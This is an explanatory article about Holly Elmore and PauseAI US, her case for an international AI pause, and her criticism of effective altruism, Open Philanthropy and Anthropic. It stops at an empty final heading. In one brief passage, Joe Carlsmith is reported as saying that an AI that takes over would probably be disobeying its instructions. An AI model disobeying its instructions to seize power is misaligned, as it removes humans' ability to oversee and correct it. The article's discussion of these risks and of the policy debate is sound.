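# Holly Elmore's case for public AI safety advocacy and her criticism of effective altruism

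## Who is Holly Elmore, and how did she come to campaign for an AI pause?

Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence until it can go ahead safely. She trained as an evolutionary biologist and spent about ten years in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Since 2023 she has argued that the danger from AI is a matter for voters and elected governments. She has also become one of EA's harshest critics, mainly because of its ties to the AI companies.

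### Effective altruism and the technical route

EA took shape around 2010 among philosophers and donors who wanted to compare charities by their results. Its members gave to global health and animal welfare. A growing share came to think that AI might kill or disempower humanity, and that preventing this mattered more than almost anything else. They shared this worry with the rationalists, a neighbouring community that formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the website LessWrong. The two communities supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such outcomes.

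Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest funder associated with EA and has funded a great deal of AI safety work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its founders present safety as the company's reason for existing, and many people from EA have gone to work there. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google to train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

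For years, people in these communities treated the danger as the technical problem of building an AI that would not come into conflict with humans even if it were powerful enough to win. They called this alignment. Elmore remembers asking early on why nobody talked to the public about it. When Liron Shapira interviewed her for *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a summer 2026 episode of his show Doom Debates, he drew out the answer she got at the time. She was told that the subject was "just so weird" that people would not engage with it, and that raising it would make the community look weird too, so it was better for the community to fix the problem itself.

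She had given a more political version of the same story in early 2024, in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She recalled people in AI safety saying that politicians would think you were crazy and you would lose whatever influence you had. Elmore did not call this foolish. She said that if no elected representative would take the subject seriously, the remaining options were to solve the problem yourself or to influence the people building the AI. These are the recollections of someone who has since fallen out with the people she describes, but MIRI's history fits them. MIRI worked on alignment theory for years and only later turned to educating the public and calling for a treaty.

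### From organiser to campaigner

Elmore earned her doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where she also organised for EA, and then worked at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in the movement. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the think tank as focused on wild animal welfare, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* introduces Elmore as a former animal welfare activist. AI was not her field, and although she knew the arguments about it and was coming round to them, she told Shapira that she had not thought about them very deeply.

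ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed that. She was alarmed by how OpenAI had built it. If the company had reached natural language mostly by applying more computing power to machine learning, she reasoned, probably no other major barrier stood in the way of much more capable systems. She credits some people with seeing this earlier, from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elmore recalls that polls then showed a majority of American adults favoured such a pause. She thought this removed the main reason for keeping quiet, since the public could evidently follow the issue.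 She began working on AI in April 2023 and expected others in EA to see the same opening. She told The Inside View that they were less keen than she had expected, so she pursued it herself and incorporated PauseAI US to do so. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, she says she felt a duty to protect sentient creatures and saw an approach that nobody was trying.

Her break with EA took more than two years. In 2023, by her account, Open Philanthropy declined to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a cause for advocacy, for reasons she found nonsensical. She left her job at Rethink Priorities that year to campaign, but kept taking part in EA discussions. In 2024, PauseAI US entered the EA Forum's donation election, in which users of the movement's main discussion site vote on how to divide a pot of money. It ranked well but narrowly missed a payout, though some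 readers of the discussion donated separately. She mostly stopped commenting after the forum's moderators reprimanded her for how she expressed her anger at other members.

In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore still wrote as someone who could not quite accept the loss, and compared herself to a spurned lover. She told Shapira that the last straw came that September, when Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a halt. She organised launch events for it, but on LessWrong, the site most closely tied to Yudkowsky's ideas, she found more enthusiasm for criticisms of the book than for the book itself. According to Shapira, the site's team replied that LessWrong was not meant for promoting books. By the end of 2025 she was telling effective altruists that she no longer considered herself one of them and that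 PauseAI US was not an EA organisation.

### What she means by a pause

Elmore wants a more extensive pause than the one in the open letter. She defined it to The Inside View as an indefinite, global halt to developing AI more advanced than what already exists, which in practice means no training runs that use significantly more resources. Ideally, a treaty negotiated through the United Nations and modeled on nuclear non-proliferation would establish the pause.

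Elmore wants an indefinite pause, meaning one with no set end date. She said she would stop campaigning if someone solved AI safety. According to her Future of Life Institute profile, she also wants "representative oversight" in place before development resumes. If fifty years of research under a pause produced no progress, she would take that as a sign that people should not build the technology at all. She prefers the word "pause", but when the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the positions in a debate on the subject, she told him to put her under "stop", only because of how he had divided them.

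Alexander had also introduced the idea of a "surgical pause", which would start at a carefully chosen moment, after researchers had learned as much as they safely could from stronger models. Elmore grants that this has some appeal in theory, but she objects that nobody knows where the danger begins, and that anyone who did know would already have solved much of the problem. Governments also move slowly, so campaigners have to start asking for a pause long before it is needed. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to wait for the perfect moment before campaigning. It is weaker against someone who would write the trigger into law now, say as a test result that automatically halts training, because that person is also asking early. Elmore and that person would still disagree about whether such a test can be trusted.

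PauseAI US asks for a global pause, not a unilateral one. In June 2025, a commenter suggested that most effective altruists would oppose a pause because it might raise the overall risk, and named the researcher Carl Shulman as an example. Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he meant unilateral pauses, and said she still partly disagreed with him even about those. The objection that a more careless country would overtake the one that stopped therefore does not directly apply to her proposal. A related doubt remains about whether rival governments would sign a treaty and keep to it.

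### PauseAI US and the groups it is confused with

PauseAI US describes its work as building a grassroots movement and lobbying lawmakers. The treaty is its highest goal, but it also supports state and federal safeguards in the meantime. In late 2025 Elmore reported a staff of three and a projected budget of $440,000, and set out to raise $1 million for 2026 to build a reserve and hire. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter, has since become a large contributor. Its *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, lists a recommended grant of $200,000, a little under half of that budget. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup from late November, Gates (2026) judges that grassroots groups remain badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Vael Gates founded such a group and is not a neutral judge, but PauseAI US, a national campaign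 with three employees, fits the description.

PauseAI Global is a separate organisation. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had run the French branch, became chief executive around the end of 2025, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. The two organisations share a name and an aim. In early 2026, PauseAI still described the American group as one of the national organisations in its network, each of which runs its own campaigns.

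That changed within months. By August a fundraising appeal from PauseAI Global, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, opened with a note that PauseAI US was a distinct entity with "a different leadership team and approach". Around the start of September, PauseAI Global's chief executive emailed supporters to say that the organization disendorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. One recipient posted the email on LessWrong as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The stated reason was attacks on people's character, which PauseAI Global condemns, though it endorses pointing out harmful actions.

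Stop AI is a separate group that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started in 2024 after a period in PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted civil disobedience that would involve breaking the law, which PauseAI rejects. Stop AI's later protests against OpenAI led to arrests. The group says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

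The similar names have caused problems. In April 2026 police arrested a man over an attempt to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and reporters found that he had posted on PauseAI's Discord chat server. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Elmore added that the server was public and international, and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising.

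### From company offices to Congress

Elmore's first protest, in the autumn of 2023, brought about 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company releasing its language models for anyone to download. The second, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven around the world timed for the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. It drew less press than she had hoped. She suspected that a park rally about an overseas summit lacked the obvious conflict that journalists could write about at a protest outside a company's office, which was partly why she chose OpenAI as the next target.

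Elmore had expected protests against the industry to be a large part of the group's work, and lobbying grew alongside them. In 2024 PauseAI US already had an organising director in Washington who met congressional staff, and it ran workshops where members of the public wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. By 2026 lobbying had become the group's main work, which Elmore now describes as helping constituents talk to their own representatives about AI danger. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of that year's training conference, mentions lobbying practice and meetings as well as sign-making and a protest, and praises local organisers who kept going back to their representatives' offices. The attendee left with a more favourable view of PauseAI's approach.

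Elmore herself had moved to Washington by the summer of 2026, though Goldman still placed her in Berkeley that April. She told Shapira that she wanted to be near this work and to speak to representatives directly. She does not regard the San Francisco protests as a mistake. She said that although they were small, they made the news and answered the obvious question of why nobody was in the street if AI is so dangerous.

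### How likely she thinks disaster is

Shapira asks his guests for their "P(doom)", the probability they put on an AI catastrophe. In summer 2026, Elmore said hers was probably 50 to 60%, higher than in the past. She also put 15 to 20% on humanity getting lucky. She did not account for the rest, which presumably covers futures in which people act in time.

She gave the number reluctantly and said she does not really think this way. She argues that people are living under the risk now and that this is intolerable even if the chance of disaster is below 50%. She compares AI development to a speeding train without brakes, which should be stopped before anyone decides whether to start it again. She told The Inside View that many people in technology assume developers may build whatever they like unless someone produces an overwhelming reason to stop them. She thinks governments should instead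 halt the work and let it continue once they are satisfied that it is safe.

So a reader who puts the risk at 5% could still accept her conclusion. The argument still depends on how large the risk is, since few people would stop the train over a one-in-a-million chance, and on what would be lost by stopping. Someone who expects advanced AI to save many lives soon, or who thinks a treaty would break down and leave the least careful developers in the lead, can agree that the present risk is intolerable and still doubt that a pause would lower it.

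## Why does Elmore think AI safety needs the public and protests?

Elmore made her fullest case for public campaigning in a September 2023 essay, written for a week-long online debate among effective altruists about pausing AI. Many of her readers doubted that campaigns change anything, so she started with examples from American history. Opponents of slavery built support for abolition through work that included Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and Frederick Douglass's speeches. The National Woman's Party pressed President Woodrow Wilson and the legislatures into backing women's right to vote. The temperance movement won a nationwide ban on alcohol that lasted from 1920 to 1933. Few people now think Prohibition was wise, but Elmore was arguing only that campaigners can get what they ask for.

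These are famous successes, so they don't show how often campaigns succeed. Elmore admitted that it is hard to prove what causes social change. Her case depends mostly on her other argument, that advocacy would be worth trying even if it worked only occasionally, because the stakes are so high and almost nobody in AI safety was doing it.

### Pressure from outside

Elmore thought AI safety had neglected campaigning partly because AI risk had once sounded like science fiction. At that time, its researchers could only play the inside game, which means seeking change by working within AI companies or government offices. The outside game puts pressure on those institutions through protests, campaigns and voters. By August 2023, AI risk sounded less far-fetched. The AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted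 to develop AI slowly and deliberately.

Elmore wanted public pressure to help people working on AI safety from the inside. The Alignment Research Center, for example, tested companies' models for dangerous abilities and depended on those companies for access. With enough public pressure, she argued, the companies might be begging for the tests. She also hoped that a loud demand for a pause would shift the Overton window, the range of positions people can take in public without seeming absurd, so that insiders' smaller requests would look moderate. She warned that safety researchers who depend on the industry may come to share its outlook.

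Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement. Several people had told her that AI safety needed "a Humane League for AI", meaning a group that negotiates reforms with companies, instead of public advocacy. She pointed out that the Humane League holds protests. It also works alongside Direct Action Everywhere, a more radical group that might break into a factory farm at night, take animals away and film the conditions. A company facing both groups has good reason to settle with the Humane League. One group's hostility toward a company also need not prevent another group from having good relations with it. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated the meat producer Tyson's investment in a "clean meat" start-up while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media.

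A food company can switch to cage-free eggs and still sell food, whereas a pause would take away much of what a frontier AI company exists to do. Campaigns like the Humane League's might persuade AI companies to accept outside testing of their models, but they are much less likely to make a company pause, which is why Elmore looks to governments for that.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that radicals make moderates look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when its movement also contained a radical one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands did not. PauseAI US combines a radical demand with lawful tactics, so these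 results give little reason to expect its call for a pause to help moderates in this way. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, found that extreme tactics lowered support for the movements that used them.

Elmore also thought public support would give politicians the backing to regulate AI. She wanted regulation to slow the industry down, an effect people usually complain about. US law requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before work starts, which by one estimate takes 3.4 years on average. Some experts in 2023 thought AI might become an existential danger within five years, so a similar delay would have covered much of the time they thought was left. But it would bind only developers within the law's reach, and it could also hold up safety research.

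### Why she chose "pause"

A campaign has room for only a few words, and Elmore wanted words that would do no harm if people misunderstood them. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and someone who misunderstands it might support more powerful AI. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. Someone who only roughly understands "Pause AI" will probably still want companies to slow down.

Elmore learned at her first protest, at Meta, how easily a message can be misunderstood. She described the protest a few weeks later in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, an October 2023 conversation with Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. She had thought that asking Meta not to release its models was a simple message, but some people on Twitter took her to mean that foreign companies could not build models as powerful as Meta's, and implied that she was racist.

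The word "pause" also puts the burden of proof on developers, where Elmore thinks it belongs. If the public came to agree, she expected benefits even without a full pause. Licensing and monitoring would look like modest compromises, politicians would have more support against industry lobbyists, and companies might adopt stronger safety measures to protect their image. One of her co-organisers told her he was more confident that advocating a pause was good than that a pause itself was good.

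Miles held the opposite view. He came to agree that pausing would be better than not pausing, but he was unsure whether campaigning for a pause would make the world better. He found politics too chaotic to predict, and shouting for a policy felt almost dishonest to him if he saw even a 20% chance that it would make things worse. His sign at the Meta protest read "Careful Now".

Elmore replied that a protest sign conveys a direction. Passers-by learn from it that AI is dangerous and that something can be done, and she said a broad statement can still be true. In her essay, she had similarly told people who found the campaign's demands too vague that advocates supply the spirit of a law and leave the wording to legislatures. That is a fair division of labour for a movement trying to win support. But someone else must then work out how countries would verify a treaty and when development could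 restart, and whether a pause works will largely depend on those details.

Miles also worried that campaigning could damage campaigners' own reasoning. He compared careful reasoning to making semiconductors in a clean room, and political argument to mud wrestling. Someone who argues to win may choose a phrase because it is persuasive, forget why they chose it, and end up believing the distorted version. Elmore thought people could move between the two ways of talking, and that rationalists treated a single lapse as if it were fatal. An error in her own press release for a February 2024 protest, which she corrected, later led to a dispute about accuracy. Miles finished the conversation more inclined to think that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was itself a failure of rationality, though he was not fully convinced. He still did not want to campaign himself, but he wanted somebody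 to do it.

Elmore and Miles did not settle whether to combine different complaints about AI. Miles believes that most technology, including most AI so far, does good. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thinks could pursue its own aims instead of people's. He feared that if campaigners also talked about jobs and other familiar complaints, opponents would answer the weakest one and appear to win. Elmore saw the variety as a strength, because a pause would address all of these harms.

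Other people in AI safety feared that badly behaved protesters would hurt the whole field's reputation, and that companies and officials might then stop cooperating with everyone in it. Elmore answered that radical vegans, if anything, make it easier for reasonable ones to be heard, and that people would tell the groups apart as AI risk became a common topic. The attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home counts somewhat against her argument, since it quickly drew PauseAI into the story. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect, and suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet.

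### Hardware overhang and timing

The AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause altogether. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that researchers make AI safe by testing ideas on real systems, so a pause would leave them working with old models. She thought much of the theory from before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, was useless or misleading.

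She also raised the problem of hardware overhang. If a pause stopped AI training but not chip development, developers could use all the added computing power at once when the pause ended, and AI might then improve too suddenly for anyone to catch mistakes. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy about 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause.

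Elmore discussed the objection that if a law caps computing power while training methods keep improving, the next large training run after the cap rises could produce a far more capable system than anyone expected. In 2023 she granted that this could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She suggested controlling chip production more tightly, or adopting researcher Jaime Sevilla's "moving bright line", under which the permitted computing power rises on a schedule. By June 2025 she had lost patience with the objection and classed it with arguments that she said came mostly from industry apologists.

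Elmore gave a better answer in 2023. She argued that an overhang is most dangerous if a pause ends all at once, and that a pause with no end date gives governments more freedom to lift it gradually. Belrose doubted that governments would lift it gradually, because political pressure would make the exit rushed or haphazard. Belrose also thought major countries would refuse to join or would cheat, and that a body strong enough to stop them might become a permanent global tyranny.

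Scott Alexander reviewed the debate afterwards and thought the fear of tyranny was silly, since the usual problem with treaties is that countries don't sign them or that they don't work. He added that a government could negotiate a pause and sign only if enough others did, so asking for a treaty need not put it at a disadvantage. But Alexander did not want a pause to last forever. He thought AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century. Someone with those numbers could support a short pause and reject one that might never end. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, considers a permanent pause unlikely in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never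 get warm again.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose forecasts have influenced many people in AI safety, objected to the timing of a pause. In a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, he said that a pause would help most once AI can automate the work of improving AI. Progress would then be so fast that having six months instead of two for safety work could make an enormous difference, and clear evidence of AI's power would make politicians more willing to act. He thought an early pause might prevent a later one, and would use a lot of political capital for little benefit compared with work on alignment or giving governments the ability to supervise companies.

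When Elmore said that Shulman had meant only unilateral pauses, another forum user replied by quoting this interview, which partly supports both of them. Shulman's warning that the least careful companies and countries would get ahead applies only if some of them continue while others pause, and he said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. But his point about when a pause does the most good applies to global pauses too. The best outcome he described was an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time AI automates AI research.

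Elmore rejected the idea that society gets only one chance to push for a pause. She argued that people warm to a proposal as they hear more about it, so campaigning builds political capital. After a frightening incident, the public is more likely to demand a pause if it already knows the idea. This argument leaves open when a treaty should take effect, so she and Shulman could support the same campaign while disagreeing about the timing.

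### What the polls measure

In the week after the March 2023 open letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, where Elmore then worked, repeated the poll and got 51%. In a poll that August, 58% of respondents supported a six-month pause. These results justified her surprise at how receptive the public was, but she was asking for a pause much longer than six months.

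Most Americans still think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February and only 2% thought progress was too slow. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* puts the figure at 71%, citing a YouGov poll for the Economist. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in late September 64% said "too fast" and 8% said "too slow".

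These newer questions are about speed, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. The answers also don't show what people would vote on. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, but they could say the same about protecting workers and did not have to choose. Transformer reports that when a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll compared people's worries about AI, extinction came last in every demographic group. Most people may well tell pollsters they worry about extinction, as they did in 2023, and still care more about their jobs.

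Campaigners themselves act as if they still have to win the votes. Humans in Control, a group founded in January 2026 that also wants an international agreement, aims to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, conclude that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate the danger to themselves. Several of them work for campaigning organisations and have a stake in which message wins, but protest turnout is consistent with their conclusion. In March 2026, Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a San Francisco protest where Elmore spoke.

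The small size of her early protests is weaker evidence of what the wider public would do, because the people most worried about AI may have stayed at home. Elmore told Miles that she had looked for an advocacy campaign to join and found nobody else in the San Francisco area willing to run one in public. People who would not organise protests kept telling her how she should have run hers. She suspected that many feared for their job prospects.

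The AI safety field has since moved towards her view. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research, and cites a February 2026 survey in which the field's leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities.

### If the public acts for other reasons

American voters did act against the AI industry in November 2026, when they rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. Opponents' concerns included utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). In an earlier Politico poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward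 From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people supported a data centre in their area and 28% opposed one, but support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50.

Elmore's broad coalition is open to these voters, but they may not stay, because a company could remove much of their objection by paying the extra electricity costs, without making AI any safer. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement that tries to address everyone's concerns could end up dropping extinction risk and could waste the credibility that experts now have. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI anyway and that organised constituencies will shape what it does. Elmore made much the same argument in 2023, saying that if people working on AI safety stayed out of politics, the industry and politicians would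 handle the politics without them.

She also predicted then that AI would become politicised whatever campaigners did. In her nightmare scenario, Donald Trump called for a pause and his opponents turned against the idea. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that he has instead resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. So far the public has not split into opposing camps. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and 39% of adults trust neither party to handle it well. Despite the gap between the parties, a campaign for a pause can still find majorities in both.

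Grace was still arguing in November 2026 with people who see the public as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. She thinks getting the public involved is not very dangerous. She argues that badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down by accident, and that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. The data centre votes fit this expectation of delay. They also show a difficulty for Elmore, who is asking for a pause that binds every country, because local American restrictions slow only American construction.

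## Why does she say effective altruists and Anthropic are failing, and what do they answer?

Elmore expected effective altruists to join her campaign. She says the movement's early members would have eagerly taken up grassroots work on AI safety, but current members want to help build AI instead. She makes four independent accusations: safety researchers depend on the companies they should be checking; effective altruists are afraid to lose their standing with those companies; Open Philanthropy misled her about a pause because it favoured Anthropic; and Anthropic is making decisions that belong to elected governments.

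### Dependence and courage

Elmore told Shapira that technical safety researchers now either work for the AI companies or need the companies' permission to study their models. She finds this unacceptable because it leaves nobody outside the industry who can hold it to account. She also thinks effective altruists dismiss a pause to protect their reputation with the industry, since technical safety is the work they trained for and their peers most admire. She expects technical safety research to become meaningful only after a pause, when an outside regulator has real power over the companies.

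One EA Forum user offered a more ordinary explanation, that people disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how much useful safety research can happen inside companies, and how likely disaster is. Elmore replied that the disagreement goes deeper. Both could be right, since a person's salary can affect their estimate of how much good their job does.

In June 2025, Elmore accused the movement of lacking courage. She wrote that people were afraid of opposing AI companies and of losing the legitimacy that came from associating with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with this himself, especially at OpenAI. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might kill everyone. He thought that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who believe they are immune. A technical researcher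 who works with the companies added that policy professionals were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause, and thought that people who hide their opinions on the way to the top will find that nobody listens to them once they get there.

This is good evidence that the pressure exists, but weaker evidence of how many people give in to it. David Denkenberger, the forum user who had guessed that most effective altruists would oppose a pause, thought they also disliked what the companies do, such as racing each other and fighting regulation. Elmore answered that the people he had in mind were not the influential ones. Denkenberger replied that accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, are a minority in EA.

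The forum's votes partly support Denkenberger. In late 2025, after Elmore called effective altruists the hardest people to convince, another user looked up her record and found that her posts on AI had scored well on average over the previous two years. Two comments complaining that EA was too close to the AI industry had scores of 51 and 39, and PauseAI US had ranked high in the 2024 donation vote. A post telling many readers that they were selling out scored only 3, but 60 people had voted, so it must have received many votes both for and against.

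Elmore accepted that younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause, but said the hostility comes from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Voting on a forum takes little effort, and the results reveal little about who gets grants or where people take jobs. The votes are therefore evidence against her criticism when she addresses all effective altruists as "you", but they do not settle whether she is right about the people with money and influence.

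### Open Philanthropy's refusal

Elmore knew how to pitch a new cause to Open Philanthropy because she had done it for others while working at Rethink Priorities. When she suggested an AI pause in 2023, she says, the funder gave her an untrue objection. This response struck her as odd because Open Philanthropy paid for brief studies of many stranger causes. She later concluded that it had lied to serve Anthropic's interests. When she tells this story, she does not say what the objection was, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was a lie or just a bad argument.

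Elmore's case about motive rests largely on where people went after leaving Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky co-founded it and helped run it through July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and he now works at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years there before moving to Anthropic in November 2025. Elmore adds that Open Philanthropy's big AI safety initiatives are all technical and that the people who go through them mostly end up in industry.

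These moves show that the two organisations are close, but not why the funder turned down one idea in 2023. Karnofsky explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he left because he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. He had also publicly discussed a pause in *We're Not Ready*, describing one that would end only when it was clear how to go further with negligible catastrophic risk. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades or more either paused or alternating between small advances and further pauses. Still, a funder can take the idea of a pause seriously and not want to pay for a campaign.

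When a forum user suggested that the major funders were not particularly excited about PauseAI US, Elmore replied that she had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that Open Philanthropy had given her the runaround. The user answered that a refusal to fund could mean anything from strong opposition to the group narrowly missing the funder's bar.

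### Who should decide what a powerful AI values?

Elmore's complaint about legitimacy would apply even if everyone at Anthropic were honest and competent. The company employs a philosopher, Amanda Askell, to help write Claude's "constitution", which sets out the values and character Claude should have. Elmore asks why one person, or one company, should choose the values of something that may become more powerful than humanity. When Shapira objected that Askell leads a team and takes advice, Elmore answered that a team of twenty would not be enough either.

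Carlsmith took a job doing this work, and he shares much of her worry. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person, and that it matters who gets a say in what sort of powerful AIs people create. Ideally, he thought, no single government should have that power either, though he was less sure this was feasible.

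Anthropic also accepts that companies shouldn't judge their own safety. Its responsible scaling policy (RSP) describes the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that third parties decide whether each frontier developer has made an adequate case that its systems are safe. Elmore wants Anthropic to stop developing these systems while no outside body exists to make that decision, but Anthropic continues to develop them.

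### The "Anthropic defense"

The usual reason given for carrying on is that people had to build dangerous AI because the alternative was worse. Elmore calls this the "Anthropic defense", after the Nuremberg defence of Nazi officials who said they were only following orders. She objects that people who use it can invent an alternative as bad as they need. If China is the reason, she says, Anthropic should have welcomed a pause once Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had talked about working together on guardrails.

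When Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that working with frontier models had proved essential for developing new ways to reduce AI risk. In the current policy, it also argues that a pause by one developer alone would leave the least careful companies setting the pace, while the more careful company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research.

The comparison with Nuremberg is unfair in one way. Someone who claims to have followed orders denies having made the decision, whereas someone at Anthropic who uses this argument admits making it and says it was the better choice. Elmore also relies on counterfactuals, since she took up campaigning partly because nobody else was doing it. But she is right that the argument is hard to check. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and many of the people estimating what it would be like have a financial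 interest in the answer.

### Joe Carlsmith's move

Carlsmith's essay is an unusually frank version of the argument. He thought technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He did not believe any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and wrote that in a wiser world none of them would be allowed to try. He thought the benefits of advanced AI did not justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway.

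He joined Anthropic because he thought helping to design Claude's character might be his best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He admitted that this work may not address the main danger, since an AI that takes over will probably be disobeying its instructions, however well written. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because a frontier company can do things that outsiders cannot, such as study frightening behaviour in its own models and share the evidence. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, but warned that this exercise can mislead people who forget what Anthropic's staff might otherwise be doing. He was less sure of all this than he would have liked. He also thought a person could do good inside a harmful company, so his decision did not depend entirely on his view of Anthropic.

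Elmore replied "Sellout" on Twitter. She told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that people congratulated him as if listing the reasons made it all right. She thought he went because Anthropic was the most exciting place to be. A commenter on the essay called it a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were.

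Carlsmith has acknowledged his conflict of interest. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked why he would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. Carlsmith replied that he planned to accept them for now, so that he could donate the money, but also for his own security and freedom, to help his family and perhaps to have children. Another Anthropic employee thought that friends, status and a stable job biased them far more than shares did. If so, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the problem.

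All of this is a reason to trust Carlsmith less on questions that nobody else can check, such as whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it, though it doesn't show that his estimate is wrong. There is less reason to doubt his statement that the company might help cause human extinction, because that statement reflects badly on his new employer. People who campaign against AI companies also have friends and reputations to protect.

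A better objection to Carlsmith's decision is that he declined to explain his thinking on whether he could do more good elsewhere, though he said much of his uncertainty was about that. One critic suggested he could have worked for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Carlsmith supports global limits on AI in principle, but he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Elmore sees public consent as the central issue, while Carlsmith wanted to think more about what kind of public support to require. He said he might still sign.

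Shapira suggested a compromise in which people would join Anthropic only if it let them say publicly that somebody should stop the company. That would at least test whether Anthropic wants to be stopped.

### What happened to Anthropic's commitments

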